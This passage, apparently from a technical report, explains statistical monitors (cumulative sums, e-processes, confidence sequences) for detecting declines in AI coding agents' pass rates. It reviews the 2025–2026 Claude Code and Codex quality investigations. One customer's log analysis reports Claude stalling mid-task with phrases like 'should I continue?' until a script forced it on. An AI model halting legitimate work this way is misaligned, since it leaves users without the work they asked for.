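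Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (μ − xₙ)/σ − k).

Here k is usually half the fall, measured in σ, that the team wants to detect quickly. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h, and a second sum can watch for improvements in the same way. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the three charts, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the cumulative sum. In the table, its figures become days until an alarm for an agent that attempts 50 tasks a day:

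| Lasting fall in the pass rate | Shewhart | EWMA | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 3.5 points (0.5σ) | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 7 points (1σ) | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 points (2σ) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 21 points (3σ) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The newer charts detect a small fall in quality about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for a sharp fall, so people often run it alongside a cumulative sum chart.

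### A cumulative sum for passes and failures

A cumulative sum can also take each task as it comes, without waiting for the day's total. Suppose an agent has been passing 58% of its tasks and the team wants to detect a fall to 50%. Each result gets a score that compares its probability after the fall with its probability before:

- failure: ln(0.50/0.42) ≈ +0.174
- pass: ln(0.50/0.58) ≈ −0.148

The team adds the scores, resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. While the agent passes 58% of tasks, the score averages −0.013 per task and the sum keeps returning to zero. If the pass rate falls to 50%, the score averages +0.013 and the sum climbs. Without the reset, a long good period would build up a large negative sum and delay detection of a later decline.

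A threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tasks between false alarms, or 200 days at 50 tasks a day. After the fall, the sum takes roughly 9.2/0.013 ≈ 700 tasks, or two weeks, to reach the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a related quantity, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1),

where L is 0.50/0.42 ≈ 1.19 after a failure and 0.50/0.58 ≈ 0.86 after a pass. If the agent has not changed, L averages exactly 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per task, and its expected value after n tasks is n. An alarm at R = 10,000 therefore takes an average of at least 10,000 tasks. The cumulative sum can't reach 9.2 before R reaches 10,000, so it has the same guarantee.

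For the cumulative sum, this guarantee is far looser than it needs to be. A standard approximation puts its real average at about 900,000 tasks, or nearly 50 years. There are two ways to get a faster monitor:

| Monitor | Average tasks between false alarms | Tasks needed to detect a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, threshold 9.2 | About 900,000 | Roughly 700 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4.8 | About 10,000 | About 300 |
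| R, threshold 10,000 | 10,000 to 11,900 | About 340 |

The method in the second row detects a change fastest, but its threshold is correct only if the old pass rate was exactly 58% and the results are independent. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) recommends R when a team cannot calculate an exact threshold, because R always detects a change at least as soon as a cumulative sum with the same guaranteed threshold.

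R has a weaker requirement, which is that the unchanged agent's chance of failing each task must be at most 42%, whatever the earlier results were. A team can still break this requirement by running its tasks in a fixed order. If each day starts with 20 hard tasks that the unchanged agent fails 80% of the time, L averages 1.12 on those tasks and R tends to climb every morning. Drawing each task at random from the whole set, with replacement, prevents this because the chance of failing is then the same every time.

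Overloaded servers are harder to deal with because they can lower a whole day's results at once. If overload is common, it is safer to treat each day's pass rate as a single observation and estimate σ from how much that rate varies between days.

### Sudden and gradual declines

The cumulative sum in the example tends to rise only when the pass rate is below 54%, where the two scores balance. It would detect an overnight fall to 50% in about two weeks. But an agent that lost one percentage point a month would lose four points before the sum tended to rise. A Shewhart chart would do even worse. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) presents gradual shifts as the main use of the cumulative sum.

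Adding a second monitor for a smaller fall, from 58% to 54%, would let the team detect that fall after about 1,100 tasks, or three weeks. Shin and colleagues prove that the average of several statistics like R has the same guarantee as each one alone, so the team can average the two monitors' statistics and keep the threshold at 10,000. At worst, one statistic has to reach 20,000 by itself, which delays the detection of a fall to 50% by about 50 tasks.

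After a repair, the team has particular reason to suspect that the fault is still there, so it can start the cumulative sum at half its threshold instead of zero. In the textbook's example, this cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

The last time the sum was at zero is a reasonable estimate of when a sudden decline began, though it means little for a gradual one. The team can compare that date with its record of updates.

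### Bets against an unchanged agent

Statisticians explain R and similar methods in terms of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each task that the agent now fails more than 42% of the time. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.19 and a pass by 0.86. If the agent has not changed, the bet is fair, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. When a bet is fair or unfavourable if nothing has changed, its payoff is called an *e-value*, and the gambler's fortune over time is called an *e-process*.

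Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the probability of such a fortune ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the fortune after every task and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

If the agent falls to 50% as soon as the betting starts, the fortune typically reaches $20 after about 230 tasks. But the gambler loses almost everything during a long period without change. After 1,000 tasks at 58%, the typical fortune is less than a thousandth of a cent, and a fall at that point would take about 1,200 tasks to detect. The *e-detectors* of Shin and colleagues avoid this delay by starting a new gambler with $1 at every task. R is the total of these gamblers' fortunes.

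An e-detector limits how often false alarms occur, while a single e-process limits the chance of ever having one. Shin and colleagues note that a team can get the second, stronger guarantee by giving the gamblers smaller stakes that add up to at most $1. Detection then becomes slower the longer the monitor has run before the change. For a monitor meant to run for years, an occasional false alarm is usually better than this delay.

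The same approach works for graded scores, as long as they have a fixed minimum and maximum. Shin and colleagues applied it to the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers won or lost basketball games between 2010 and 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The monitor detected an improvement in the season after LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014.

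Teams that want to track the pass rate directly can use a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned moment. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each result, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, so its intervals have to be wider. After 1,500 tasks at a pass rate near 50%, the ordinary interval is ±2.5 points. One common type of confidence sequence gives ±3.9 points, even when tuned to be narrowest around that time.

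Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to watch a deployed model's error rate. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit for the present error rate exceeds the upper limit for the old one by more than a tolerance the team chooses. In one simulation, they measured the old rate on 1,000 examples, which added a margin of about 2.5 points for error in the baseline, and set the tolerance at 5 points. The method ignores harmless changes. When they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only shifting the digits sideways consistently reduced the model's accuracy, although it was perhaps the mildest distortion to a human eye.

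Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic method can be slow to detect a late decline because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a baseline of 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 42%, with an upper limit of 45%, and the tolerance is 2 points, so the method has to show that the failure rate exceeds 47%. An agent that fails half its tasks from the first day would raise an alarm after about 2,600 tasks. If the agent began failing half its tasks only after completing 10,000 at the old rate, the average would take another 16,700 tasks just to reach 47%. To avoid this delay, they suggest starting a new test at every task and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, which again limits the frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

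| Method | Guarantee while the agent is no worse | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum with an exact threshold | The average run length that the team chose | Independent results; an exactly known old pass rate |
| Single e-process, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | A failure rate no higher than the baseline on every task, whatever happened before |
| E-detector, threshold 10,000 | An average run length of at least 10,000 | The same |
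| Basic method of Podkopaev and Ramdas | At most the chosen chance of ever raising an alarm, even allowing for baseline error | Independent tasks; scores with fixed limits; correct grading |

### Monitors for language models

Li compared three of these approaches on the same anchor scores. The first was the repeated test that raised so many false alarms. The second was the Page–Hinkley detector, a version of the cumulative sum, whose threshold Li set using 60 unchanged sequences. The third was a set of e-processes, one for each criterion and direction of change. In the table, "new version" means that Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, and "stricter prompt" means that Li told the same grader to mark more harshly.

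| Method | False alarms with no change | Detected new version | Detected stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| E-processes | 3% | 97% | 97% |

The e-processes missed none of the changes. In the remaining 3% of runs, they had raised a false alarm before the change. On the second dataset, they detected the new version 83% of the time, compared with 40% for Page–Hinkley. Both methods detected every stricter prompt.

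When a team knows the distribution of scores before and after a change, the cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length, so e-processes aren't always better. Page–Hinkley's poor result may also partly reflect how Li set it up. But teams rarely know the size of a change in advance, and the e-processes needed no unchanged sequences to set their threshold.

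Li also monitored answer quality in a simulation where only the helpfulness of creative-writing answers declined. With a limited grading budget, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but one with a separate e-process for each of 30 combinations of topic and criterion often did. Each e-process had to reach 300 instead of 10 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%. Because an e-process grows exponentially after a decline, going from 10 to 300 takes only about 260 more tasks of the affected kind in the example of a fall from 58% to 50%.

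The guarantees can fail when a monitor's data don't meet their assumptions. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to a compressed model's output token by token. Each score depends on the tokens before it, so a healthy model can have stretches when high scores are normal. The paper calibrates the sum on the overall average of healthy outputs, which does not rule out such stretches, and acknowledges that the formal limit on false alarms therefore does not strictly hold. Long agent logs probably have the same problem, because one mistake often leads to several more.

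A monitor may also raise an alarm because users have started sending different tasks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for this. It ranks each new example against earlier ones by how badly the model's prediction fits. The p-value is the share of examples that fit at least as badly, and if nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The method then bets on the next p-value. If it bets on low values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies its fortune by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the chance that the fortune ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c.

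*WATCH* handles a mild change in the inputs by giving more weight to earlier examples that resemble the new ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, *WATCH* compares them mainly with earlier young adults and raises no alarm. It does raise an alarm if a new microbe makes children sicker than the model predicted. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If it detects no change in the patients' ages, an alarm suggests that the disease has changed.

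A team could use the same idea to compare an agent's hard tasks with earlier hard tasks. The guarantee would hold only if the weights were right, which would depend on how well the team could measure difficulty. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication to add a missing assumption, though they report that this did not affect their practical or experimental claims.

### Baselines that move

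A monitor doesn't need a separate baseline if it compares recent results with slightly older ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) builds one confidence sequence forward from the start of monitoring and another backward from the present, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. Larger declines trigger the alarm sooner. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to cases where the old distribution is unknown too. These methods suit a customer who has just started using an agent, but they can't detect a decline that happened before monitoring began.

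*ADWIN*, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. After each result, it considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. In its simplest form, it reports a change if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ),

where n is the length of the window and δ sets the false-alarm rate. It then drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and the comparison becomes more sensitive. With 5,000 older results and δ = 0.05, ADWIN would need about 1,300 newer ones to detect a fall from 58% to 50%. It is slower than the cumulative sum, but nobody has to give it the old pass rate or the size of the fall.

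Dropping the old results makes sense for a program that needs to adapt to new conditions, but a team that wants to know whether its agent has got worse needs those results for comparison. After ADWIN reports a fall in the pass rate from 58% to 50%, it compares new results against 50%. If the team dismisses that alarm, it won't get another unless the pass rate changes again.

Worse, a monitor that uses a fixed-length window may never raise an alarm during a slow decline. Suppose an agent loses one point a month, and the team compares each week with the 30 days before it. The midpoints of the two periods are about 18 days apart, so the expected gap is only 0.6 points. With 350 tasks a week, the standard error is at least 2.6 points. The gap stays at 0.6 points however long the decline lasts, so the monitor could raise no alarm for a year while the agent lost 12 points. Hourly log-probability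 tracking, which compares one day with the day before, is likewise suited to sudden changes.

The same thing can happen with methods that have a formal guarantee. *WATCH*, by Prinster and colleagues, can add new examples to those it compares against. If it does, bad results gradually become part of the baseline, and enough evidence of a change has to build up before that happens.

### Control limits from a small baseline

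A fixed baseline doesn't shift along with a slow decline, but it is estimated from a limited sample, so it has some error. Does and colleagues describe the usual practice in factories, which is to set the limits from 20 to 40 groups of about five measurements each. Charles Quesenberry later recommended about 300 single observations, so that a chart would perform as intended on average. But baselines vary by chance from team to team, and some charts need several thousand observations before most teams get close to the average run length they wanted. Does and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, for the finding that charts with estimated limits can raise many more false alarms than intended.

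An estimate of σ from 25 daily scores is typically off by about 14%. If it is 14% too low, the three-sigma limits are really at 2.58σ, and the average time between false alarms falls from 370 days to about 100.

Errors in the average matter even more for a cumulative sum, because they add up from task to task. The table gives the approximate average number of tasks between false alarms for the earlier sum, which was set to detect a fall from 58% to 50%. In each row the agent is unchanged, but its true pass rate may be lower than the 58% the team measured.

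| True pass rate | Threshold 4.8 | Threshold 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| 57% | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| 56% | 2,600 | 31,000 |
| 55% | 1,500 | 8,500 |

A baseline from 655 runs has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the baseline is one standard error too high, the threshold of 4.8 gives a false alarm about every 50 days instead of every 200.

Does and colleagues favour setting the limits so that at least 90% or 95% of the baselines a team might have drawn would give the intended average run length or a longer one. They report that this slows detection only slightly for EWMA charts. In the example, the threshold of 9.2 happens to meet the 90% standard for a baseline of 655 runs and a target of 10,000 tasks. That threshold seemed far too cautious when the old pass rate was treated as exactly known, but most of the caution is necessary with a baseline of this size. As a result,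 the sum takes about 700 tasks instead of 300 to detect a fall to 50%. A larger baseline would allow a lower threshold.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The statistics-software company SAS lists three ways to design a cumulative sum, based on average run length, error probabilities or cost. A cost-based design requires estimates of the cost of a false alarm, the cost of each day a decline goes undetected, and the number of declines expected in a year.

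Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but delays the detection of every real decline. For the cumulative sum in the example, raising it by 0.1 cuts the number of false alarms by about 10% and adds 0.1/0.013 ≈ 8 tasks to each delay. The total cost is lowest when these two effects balance, which gives a simple rule:

yearly cost of false alarms ≈ declines per year × cost of 1/0.013 ≈ 77 tasks of delay.

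At 50 tasks a day, 77 tasks take about a day and a half. The team should therefore be willing to spend about as much on false alarms as it would lose from a day and a half of each decline it expects.

Suppose the team expects one decline a year, and each alarm costs $1,000 for a graded test and some staff time. If an undetected decline costs $100 a day, the team should accept about one false alarm every six or seven years, or about $150 a year. That requires a threshold of about 7.2, and detection takes about ten days. If a decline costs $2,000 a day, the team should accept about three false alarms a year. The threshold is then about 4.2, and detection takes about five days.

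The estimates can be rough, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the costs. In this example, a decline that costs 20 times as much lowers the threshold by only 3. If the team's estimate is off by a factor of two, the team detects the decline only about a day earlier or later than it should.

The rule assumes that the team investigates every alarm, but according to Does and colleagues, too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a monitor altogether. With 50 tasks a day, one false alarm per 10,000 tasks and one real decline a year, only about a third of alarms would be genuine. That is enough to justify running a graded test, but not replacing the agent or publicly accusing its provider. Doing either by mistake costs much more than $1,000, so the team should set a higher threshold for those actions or wait for the graded test's result.

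## What investigations of deployed agents found

User complaints prompted the main published investigations of coding agents in 2025 and 2026, when the companies' own tests showed nothing wrong. Anthropic published two investigations of Claude, in September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI published one of Codex in October 2025. A Claude Code customer also published an analysis of his own logs shortly before Anthropic's second report. Unlike customers, the companies could inspect their servers and rerun old versions of their software, but they still needed weeks to find some of the faults.

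### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in time:

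| Fault | Began | Models | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Generally worse answers |
| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of tokens | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug dropped the likeliest token | Late August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | A prompt that worked once could fail the next time |

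The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

An average over all requests would barely have changed. Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example assumes that they passed 50% of the time instead of 60% and that each task took one request. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.08 points, and a team would need about 3 million tasks to detect the drop, even if it used the same tasks before and after. With 16% misrouted, the rate would fall by 1.6 points, and the team would need about 7,400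 tasks. If it ran the same tasks on both types of server, it would need only about 190, because it would be measuring the full ten-point difference.

The fault could affect some users far more than average because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many, so one user could truthfully report a collapse in quality while another saw no change.

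The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, some of the arithmetic for Claude's token probabilities ran at 16 bits and some at 32. The two could give different results for which token was most likely, so that token was sometimes excluded from selection. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025, it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The result also depended on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

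Engineers confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on 4 September. They withdrew it from Opus 3 eight days later, after noticing user complaints that matched the bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed this. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a score for the finished task may not change, as with the bad tool calls made by Jang and colleagues' compressed Gemma agent. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they had few examples of failure to study. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a seemingly routine traffic change.

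The company has since built evaluations that better separate a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault. To catch problems like the stray Thai and Chinese characters, it added a pre-release check that looks for unexpected characters and needs no grader.

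### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex had grown since around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex, but neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the Codex team's findings.

The team had an unusually good baseline for the harness because it could still run old releases of the Codex command-line program. It tested every version from 0.40 to the latest. Version 0.45 had improved the file-editing tool, and as the team expected, it performed as well as before with about 10% fewer tokens. The tests could therefore detect a real change, at least in token use. Separate tests found no harm from web search or from two months of changes to prompts.

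However, a version sweep runs each old program against today's model and servers. If those had got worse since September, every version would score lower, and the sweep would show no difference between versions. The team partly addressed this by testing each type of hardware, and found slight performance problems on some older machines.

OpenAI also trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) from their software version, operating system, plan, time of day and the hardware that served them. Retention is a crude signal of quality, because people also stop using Codex when they take a break or switch to a rival. But users don't choose the hardware that serves them, so a link between hardware and retention is less likely to reflect differences among users than a link between plan and retention. The analysis gave some support to the findings of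 the hardware tests, and OpenAI removed the machines.

Many early complaints concerned compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and in tests, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Greater use of compaction, like a shift toward harder tasks, can lower the overall success rate even if the agent does no worse on any given kind of session. A probe set of short tasks would not detect this decline. OpenAI changed the software to stop making summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

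The team traced another complaint, that Codex switched languages mid-sentence, to a bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so a test of 300 sessions would contain no cases about half the time, and a single case would hardly change the pass rate. Someone reading the complaints, however, can recognize the symptom at once.

In another check, which needed no statistics, engineers compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of versions of the Responses API, which passes requests from Codex to the model. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the tools and, after further analysis, concluded that these were harmless. If a comparison like this shows that a harness is sending the model exactly the same text and settings as before, those inputs can be ruled out as the cause of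 a change in the model's answers.

OpenAI found no single large cause. It attributed the complaints to a mix of small faults and changes in use, including more elaborate setups with more add-on tools. The published account gives no figures for the loss from old hardware or from compaction, so readers can't tell whether the two together were large enough to explain the complaints. It also doesn't compare GPT-5-Codex with the model before it, although the complaints grew around the launch. Some users may simply have preferred the earlier model for their work.

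### A customer's log of Claude Code

In early April 2026, a complaint on GitHub described Claude Code as unusable for complex engineering. LeadDev attributes the analysis behind it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo filed the complaint, but Ben Vanik says he wrote the report, with Claude producing it from his data. Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. Several signals in them changed a great deal:

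| Signal | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

These changes are all in the same direction and are too large to be chance variation between single edits. An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code, and Vanik describes cases where Claude inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it. The figures' value as evidence about the agent depends on whether the first two weeks are a fair baseline.

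Missing logs limited Vanik's choice of dates. Claude Code deletes old session logs by default, after 20 days according to him, and he had lost those from January, when he did most of his work. He remembers January as good but can't check that against detailed logs. The surviving baseline is also small. The percentages in his table imply about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March.

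Claude's ratio of files read to edits was also unstable during the fortnight that Vanik calls good. Its largest fall came within that period, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January, for which the logs cover only three days, to 6.3 the week after. In the following weeks it was 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. One possible reason is that an agent reads a lot when it starts on unfamiliar code and less once it begins to change that code. If so, the ratio might have kept falling for a while even if the agent had not changed.

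Anthropic also changed the agent during the baseline period. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began to use *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides how long to think. If Vanik switched to the new model at once, his baseline mixes ten days of the old agent with four of the new one. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, which makes February a better month than March to look for the cause.

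His work also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Someone who supervises ten agents will probably explain less to each and may interrupt them for different reasons. Vanik acknowledges this growth but blames the decline for much of an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February count must be incomplete, because he also reports 5,608 prompts that month, and nearly every prompt should lead to at least one request. With 5,608 requests in February, the rise would be only about 21-fold.

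One of the signals has no baseline. Vanik wrote a script that detects when Claude tries to stop with phrases such as "should I continue?" or "known limitation", and makes it keep working. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and he reports that it had never fired before, but it did not exist in February. He wrote it because Claude had begun to behave this way, and he added each phrase after a particular incident. Searching the old logs for the same phrases would have given a fairer comparison. The counts are also inconsistent, adding up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

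### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Vanik attributed the decline to Claude having begun to think less. Claude Code gradually stopped showing Claude's thinking between 5 and 12 March, so he needed another way to measure its length. Each block of thinking leaves a *signature* in the log, a string of characters that remains when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971, so one accounts for about 94% of the variation in the other.

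The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the proxy on blocks with hidden text, and a change in signature format would have made it inaccurate. But most of the drop came in February, when the text was still visible, and so does not depend on the proxy.

The same figures count against the report's main claim, that the decline coincided with the hiding of the thinking. After Anthropic hid all of it, the estimated median was about 600 characters, slightly more than in early March. Claude may have been thinking much less than in January, but the decline didn't begin when the text disappeared.

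Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. He found that before 8 March, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest. Afterwards it was 8.8 times as long, but that figure comes from an hour with only 13 samples. Excluding that hour and another with 50 samples brings the ratio back to 2.6. Claude also thought less in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what many users had supposed. Vanik suggests that evening traffic might be the cause, but he had no traffic measurements to compare.

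### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking changed only the display. He warned that someone analysing the logs might mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. The estimate from signatures avoids that error. But Cherny also describes the text that users could see as summaries, so Vanik may have calibrated the estimate on the length of summaries instead of the thinking itself.

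Cherny named two changes that could have reduced thinking: adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, and a lower default reasoning effort, introduced in early March. He said the team had evaluated both carefully and that users could reverse either one. Vanik replied that he had seen shallow thinking even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither change would explain his March figures, but he did not say when he used them.

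A few hours later, Cherny had read five transcripts from another user. Every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for the payment company Stripe's software. The turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off.

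This pattern came from a few sessions that a user had chosen because they contained failures, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. The user who had sent the transcripts switched off adaptive thinking and soon reported more poor results, while someone else said that switching it off made a huge difference. Running the same requests many times with the setting on and off would have been better evidence of its effect than either report.

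### What the April 2026 post-mortem confirmed

On 23 April, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, and blamed the lower default effort, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning and the system-prompt line that limited Claude's words between tool calls. LeadDev quotes a software consultant who pointed out that the announcement came about seven weeks after the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on.

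Anthropic had lowered the default effort because some users waited so long for an answer that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the agent produced slightly worse results with much shorter delays on most tasks with the lower setting. The company told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Anthropic had not changed the model, and it later said that accepting slightly worse results in return for speed was the wrong choice.

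The bug that discarded reasoning came from a change meant to save money. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing all but the latest block on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The requests also stopped matching the text that Anthropic's servers had stored for reuse, which Anthropic thinks explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

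This bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by staff. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. That change and an experiment on the company's internal servers delayed engineers in reproducing the bug, and they took over a week to confirm the cause.

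The prompt line had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, and Anthropic does not give the number of tasks. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely, and removing the line had little downside.

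These findings support some of Vanik's claims better than others:

| Claim in the log analysis | What Anthropic's statements add |
|---|---|
| Claude worked less carefully in March | Default effort was lower from 4 March, which would matter if Vanik was using the default |
| It became still more erratic in late March | The bug that discarded reasoning began on 26 March |
| Thinking and file reading fell sharply in February | None of the three causes had started |
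| Hiding the thinking went with a loss of quality | Cherny says that it changed only the display |
| Anthropic rationed thinking when servers were busy | Anthropic denies degrading its models intentionally |

The late-March figures fit well. Vanik interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April, about twice the rate of the preceding weeks. Someone with many sessions open would also often leave one idle for an hour. But the largest falls in his data came in February. Adaptive thinking dates from then and could plausibly have shortened reasoning, as could the new model or a change in his own work. The post-mortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so Cherny's suspicion about it has been neither confirmed nor withdrawn.

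### User complaints as evidence

In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed a real problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints also led OpenAI to find faults that were real but apparently small. A wave of complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate. It is harder to tell how often complaints reflect a real fault, because a company that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish the result.

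The complaints were much less reliable about causes. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users suspected Anthropic of deliberately saving computing power, and that the company did little to reassure them when it first implied that users were to blame. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. A shortage of computing power could still have made faster settings that used less of it more attractive to Anthropic, but the published evidence does not show whether it did.

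Outside measurements did not establish how large the decline was. Nolan quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nobody can judge that figure without the number of tasks and the dates of the baseline. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is hardly evidence of a decline, and the tests could reflect faults in the Claude Code harness only if Veracode ran them through it.

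A count of dissatisfied users can prove little by itself, as a later poll about Google's Gemini shows. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, describes a poll in autumn 2026 in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it had not, and the rest were unsure or did not use it. The standard error is only about 1.4 points, but the voters chose to answer a poll about whether Gemini had got worse, after reports that it was getting "dumber", so they may not represent users in general. The results also list no answer for people who thought it had improved.

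Even a representative poll would have had trouble showing whether Gemini had become worse or users had come to expect more. One reader who thought Gemini had last been competitive in December 2025 also used Claude Code every day at work, and found Gemini poor by comparison. Gemini could have fallen behind in that comparison without getting worse. Asking a random sample of users the same question every month about both Gemini and a rival product would at least give a baseline, and would show whether users had become harder to please in general.

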